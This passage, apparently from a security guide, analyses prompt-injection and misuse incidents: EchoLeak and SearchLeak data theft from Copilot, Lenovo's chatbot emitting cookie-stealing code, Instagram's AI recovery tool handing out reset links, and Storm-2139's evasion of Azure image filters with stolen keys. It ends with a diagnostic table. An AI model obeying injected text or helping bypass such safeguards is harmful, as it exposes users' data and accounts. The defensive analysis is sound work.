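The researchers called the weakness a "scope violation", meaning that text from an outsider could control what Copilot did with an insider's data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He had already seen such attacks in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. A workplace assistant without private data would be nearly useless, and one that can't read outside emails would be much less useful, so removing the way to send data out would probably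 reduce its usefulness the least.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, as well as reported options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Stripping links stops a known form of the attack. Restricting external communications reduces the exposure itself, but Copilot may then ignore some relevant emails.

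*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete theft of data from a product in use, but the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers.

*Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The attack also began with an email, but the user had to click a link in Copilot's answer before any data left.

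*SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the data security company that found the flaw, describes another case, in which one click on a link to Microsoft's own site could make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and leak what it found. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned active code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it streamed, so the data had leaked before the safeguard ran. Asynchronous moderation can similarly let users see harmful text before it has been checked. The data again left through a Microsoft service on the list of permitted sites. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw too (CVE-2026-42824).

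These three flaws suggest that closing one route for data to leave still leaves others for researchers to find. They don't prove that Microsoft's earlier repairs failed, because the data left by a different route each time and Microsoft hasn't published everything it changed. In SearchLeak, Copilot had the victim's full permissions, so any new route exposed everything the victim could open. Varonis recommends making code harmless at the moment the browser displays it, and checking the list of permitted sites for services that fetch other addresses. When Amazon's assistant Q for Business had a similar flaw, Amazon went further and stopped displaying links as clickable. That is less convenient for users, but it doesn't depend on recognising every way to write a link.

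Monitoring by the victim's company may not help much either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The request that carried the stolen data came from the service's servers, so the victim's company might find no trace of it in its browser or computer logs.

### Lenovo's support chatbot

Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, was built on GPT-4. According to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), the outlet's researchers needed only one message of about 400 characters to make Lena include web page code in its answer. Lenovo's system saved the answer without making the code harmless. When a human support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser ran the code and sent out the agent's *session cookies*, the small pieces of data that keep a person logged in.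 Anyone with these cookies may be able to use the support system as that agent, without a password.

This is *cross-site scripting*, an old type of flaw in which a website treats somebody's text as part of its own code. The chatbot created a new way to exploit it. Lenovo presumably wouldn't have let a stranger put code on its support agents' screens, but it trusted text from its own assistant.

The message began with a question about a laptop, and the harmful part of the answer was an instruction to the browser. A moderation filter checks for content such as hate or violence, so it would probably have passed both the message and the answer. An attack detector might have noticed the message's odd formatting demands, but another attacker could have phrased them differently. If the application had encoded the answer as plain text, the browser would have shown the agent a line of strange symbols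 instead of running the instruction.

Cybernews doesn't mention a moderation filter, so the case isn't evidence that Lenovo relied on one. The missing safeguards it lists are mainly checks on the chatbot's input and output. Cybernews recommends a list of permitted characters for customers' messages, the removal of code from answers, a strict content security policy and minimal permissions. Removing or encoding the code addresses the weakness most directly. Restricting characters would annoy customers and might not help, because a model can write code in response to a request in plain words.

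Lenovo confirmed the flaw and said it had taken "corrective actions", but its statement didn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether it made all code in the chatbot's answers harmless or only blocked messages like the one the researchers sent. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) repeated the warning that attackers might also have installed backdoors or moved through the company's network. The researchers demonstrated the cookie theft but didn't attempt either of these.

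### Instagram's account recovery in 2026

A case from 2026 is closer to the retailer's because the assistant could do something valuable. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reported that outsiders had exploited a vulnerability in an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts. According to records at the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026), the breach began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people.

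The Decoder reported that the tool could send password reset links to email addresses that nobody had verified. An attacker could therefore ask for help with someone else's account and receive the link. *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) quotes Meta's lawyer as writing that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta located the bug in a separate part of the code, according to CyberInsider.

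If Meta is right, a better-behaved model might not have prevented the breach. Account recovery requests are routine for a recovery assistant, and a polite reply to one contains nothing for a moderation filter to flag. The system needed a fixed rule that reset links go only to an address already on the account. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* focuses more on the assistant's authority and argues that security depends on whether an agent can verify who is asking it to act. It also quotes the analyst Rebecca Wettemann on businesses' fear that an AI system will refund "a bunch of transactions" overnight.

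The record describes a monitoring safeguard but no moderation filter. In a March blog post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said its AI support system could prevent takeovers by detecting a login from a new location followed by a password change and profile edits. That is a sensible pattern to look for, but by Meta's dates the attackers had more than six weeks. Meta may not have applied this monitoring to accounts that its tool had helped reset; the published notices don't show whether it did.

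It isn't clear who found the flaw first. Meta dates its discovery to 31 May, the day instructions began to spread on the messaging service Telegram, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). But Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, before the start date Meta gave regulators.

Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the manipulated links, forced affected users to choose new passwords and, according to its notice to those users, fixed the bug. On 1 June its spokesperson said the issue was resolved. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed a claim from a Telegram channel that Meta had only removed a button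 from the app, leaving the function behind it available to anyone who could reach it another way. Nobody has confirmed this, and some of the later losses may have had other causes. But the claim describes a common mistake, which a team can check for by repeating the attack through every route to the function, including any the app no longer shows.

Engadget also reported that attackers could request resets for accounts with two-factor authentication but couldn't take over those accounts. Jane Manchun Wong, a developer known for analysing apps, disputed this and said a secondary account had been hijacked despite the extra protection. If Engadget is right, a second check that the assistant couldn't change limited the damage, much as the payment rule does for the retailer.

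### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In the Storm-2139 case, the harm was in the content itself, and Microsoft had both a filter and monitoring in place. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), submitted to a federal court in Virginia, alleges that a group used stolen customer keys to generate thousands of harmful images through the Azure OpenAI service, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The complaint gives only Microsoft's account.

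According to the complaint, the service also automatically rewrote image prompts to make them safer, so moderation wasn't its only safeguard. The case still illustrates a weakness that moderation couldn't repair.

Many requests contained material the filter was meant to catch, and it evidently rejected some of them. But Microsoft alleges that the group's software reported when the service refused a prompt, and tried to stop the service from automatically rewriting prompts. According to Microsoft, these features and the access the keys provided helped the group work out how to get around the safeguards.

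The underlying weakness was that Azure's software treats anyone who presents a valid key as the customer. The complaint alleges that three of the users gained unlawful access but apparently didn't generate anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. A perfect moderation filter would have let all their requests through, even though they were using someone else's service. A thief with the key of a customer approved for weaker filtering would presumably get the weaker filtering too, though Microsoft doesn't allege that this happened.

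Microsoft says in the complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says members exploited credentials that customers had exposed publicly. Developers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, and criminals run programs that search for such keys. Microsoft advises customters to use its identity service, Entra ID, for serious work, or to monitor who has access to their keys and replace them regularly. But it also says keys are the default method for most Azure services. Many customers will keep the default even though Microsoft advises against it, so Microsoft is responsible for some of the repair.

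Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. Abuse monitoring may have led to the discovery, but the complaint doesn't establish that. The company revoked the group's access, added safeguards and obtained a court order to seize a website, according to Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (*Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*). Microsoft later named four defendants.

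Revoking a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but the customer also has to find out how it leaked, or the replacement may leak in the same way. Because Microsoft emails customers when it confirms abuse, a warning that a customer can't explain may be the first sign of a stolen key. Tightening the customer's own filter in response would not fix the leak.

### From symptom to repair

A falling block rate is easy to misread as good news. If a filter's blocks fall from 400 a week to 100 while traffic stays the same, the attackers may have given up, the filter may have stopped working properly, or the attackers may have found wordings that it misses. The team can test this by sending 50 old test attacks and 50 rewordings of them through the live system. If the filter misses most of the old ones, it is probably broken or misconfigured. If it catches 48 of the old ones but only 20 of the rewordings,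 attackers could be evading it, and someone should read a sample of the traffic it passed.

Repeated refusals on one account could be caused by someone refining a jailbreak, a thief using a stolen key, or a nurse who asks about overdoses because of her job. The order of the requests often helps distinguish these cases. An attacker tends to keep the goal and change the wording, while someone with an unusual job tends to ask different questions on the same subject.

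A patch that blocks only one wording of an attack is easiest to mistake for a full fix just after the team installs it, because the original attack no longer works. The team should reword the attack and try it with the filter off. If the forbidden action still happens, the weakness is still there.

| Symptom | Likely weakness | Confirming test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks fall while traffic stays the same | Attackers evade the filter, or the filter isn't running | Send old and reworded test attacks, look for filter errors, and read a sample of unblocked traffic | Restore or update the filter, then fix whatever the new wordings can reach |
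| One account collects repeated refusals | A user is refining a jailbreak, or a thief has the account's key | Read the requests in order and compare their origin with the customer's own logs | Restrict the account or replace the key; adjust the settings if the user is honest |
| Answers are clean, but the assistant makes unexpected tool calls | The assistant obeys untrusted text and has too much authority | Replay the source documents with the filter off and compare each tool call with the user's request | Separate instructions from data and put a fixed rule in front of the action |
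| A patch stops the original attack, but similar attacks continue | The patch recognises one wording and leaves the fault in place | Try rewordings, other languages and other routes, with the filter off | Repair the permission or the code that lets the action happen |
| Blocks on many accounts follow the same document | Indirect prompt injection | Run the same task with and without the document | Isolate the document, then limit what text from outsiders can influence |
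| Answers contain links, images or code that nobody requested | The application displays the model's output without encoding it | Have the model write harmless formatting code and see whether the browser acts on it | Encode the output as the browser displays it, and stop images from loading from outside sites |
| Usage appears that the customer's application never sent | A key has leaked | Match the provider's records against the application's logs | Replace the key, find the leak and switch to short-lived credentials |
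| Account details change after a polite chat | Nothing outside the model checks who is asking | Request a change to a test account from an unregistered address | Check identity in ordinary code before the change |
| Complaints fall after a stricter filter setting, but losses continue | The team measures text and not actions | Compare payments or other actions with independent records | Fix the faulty action and add it to the dashboard |
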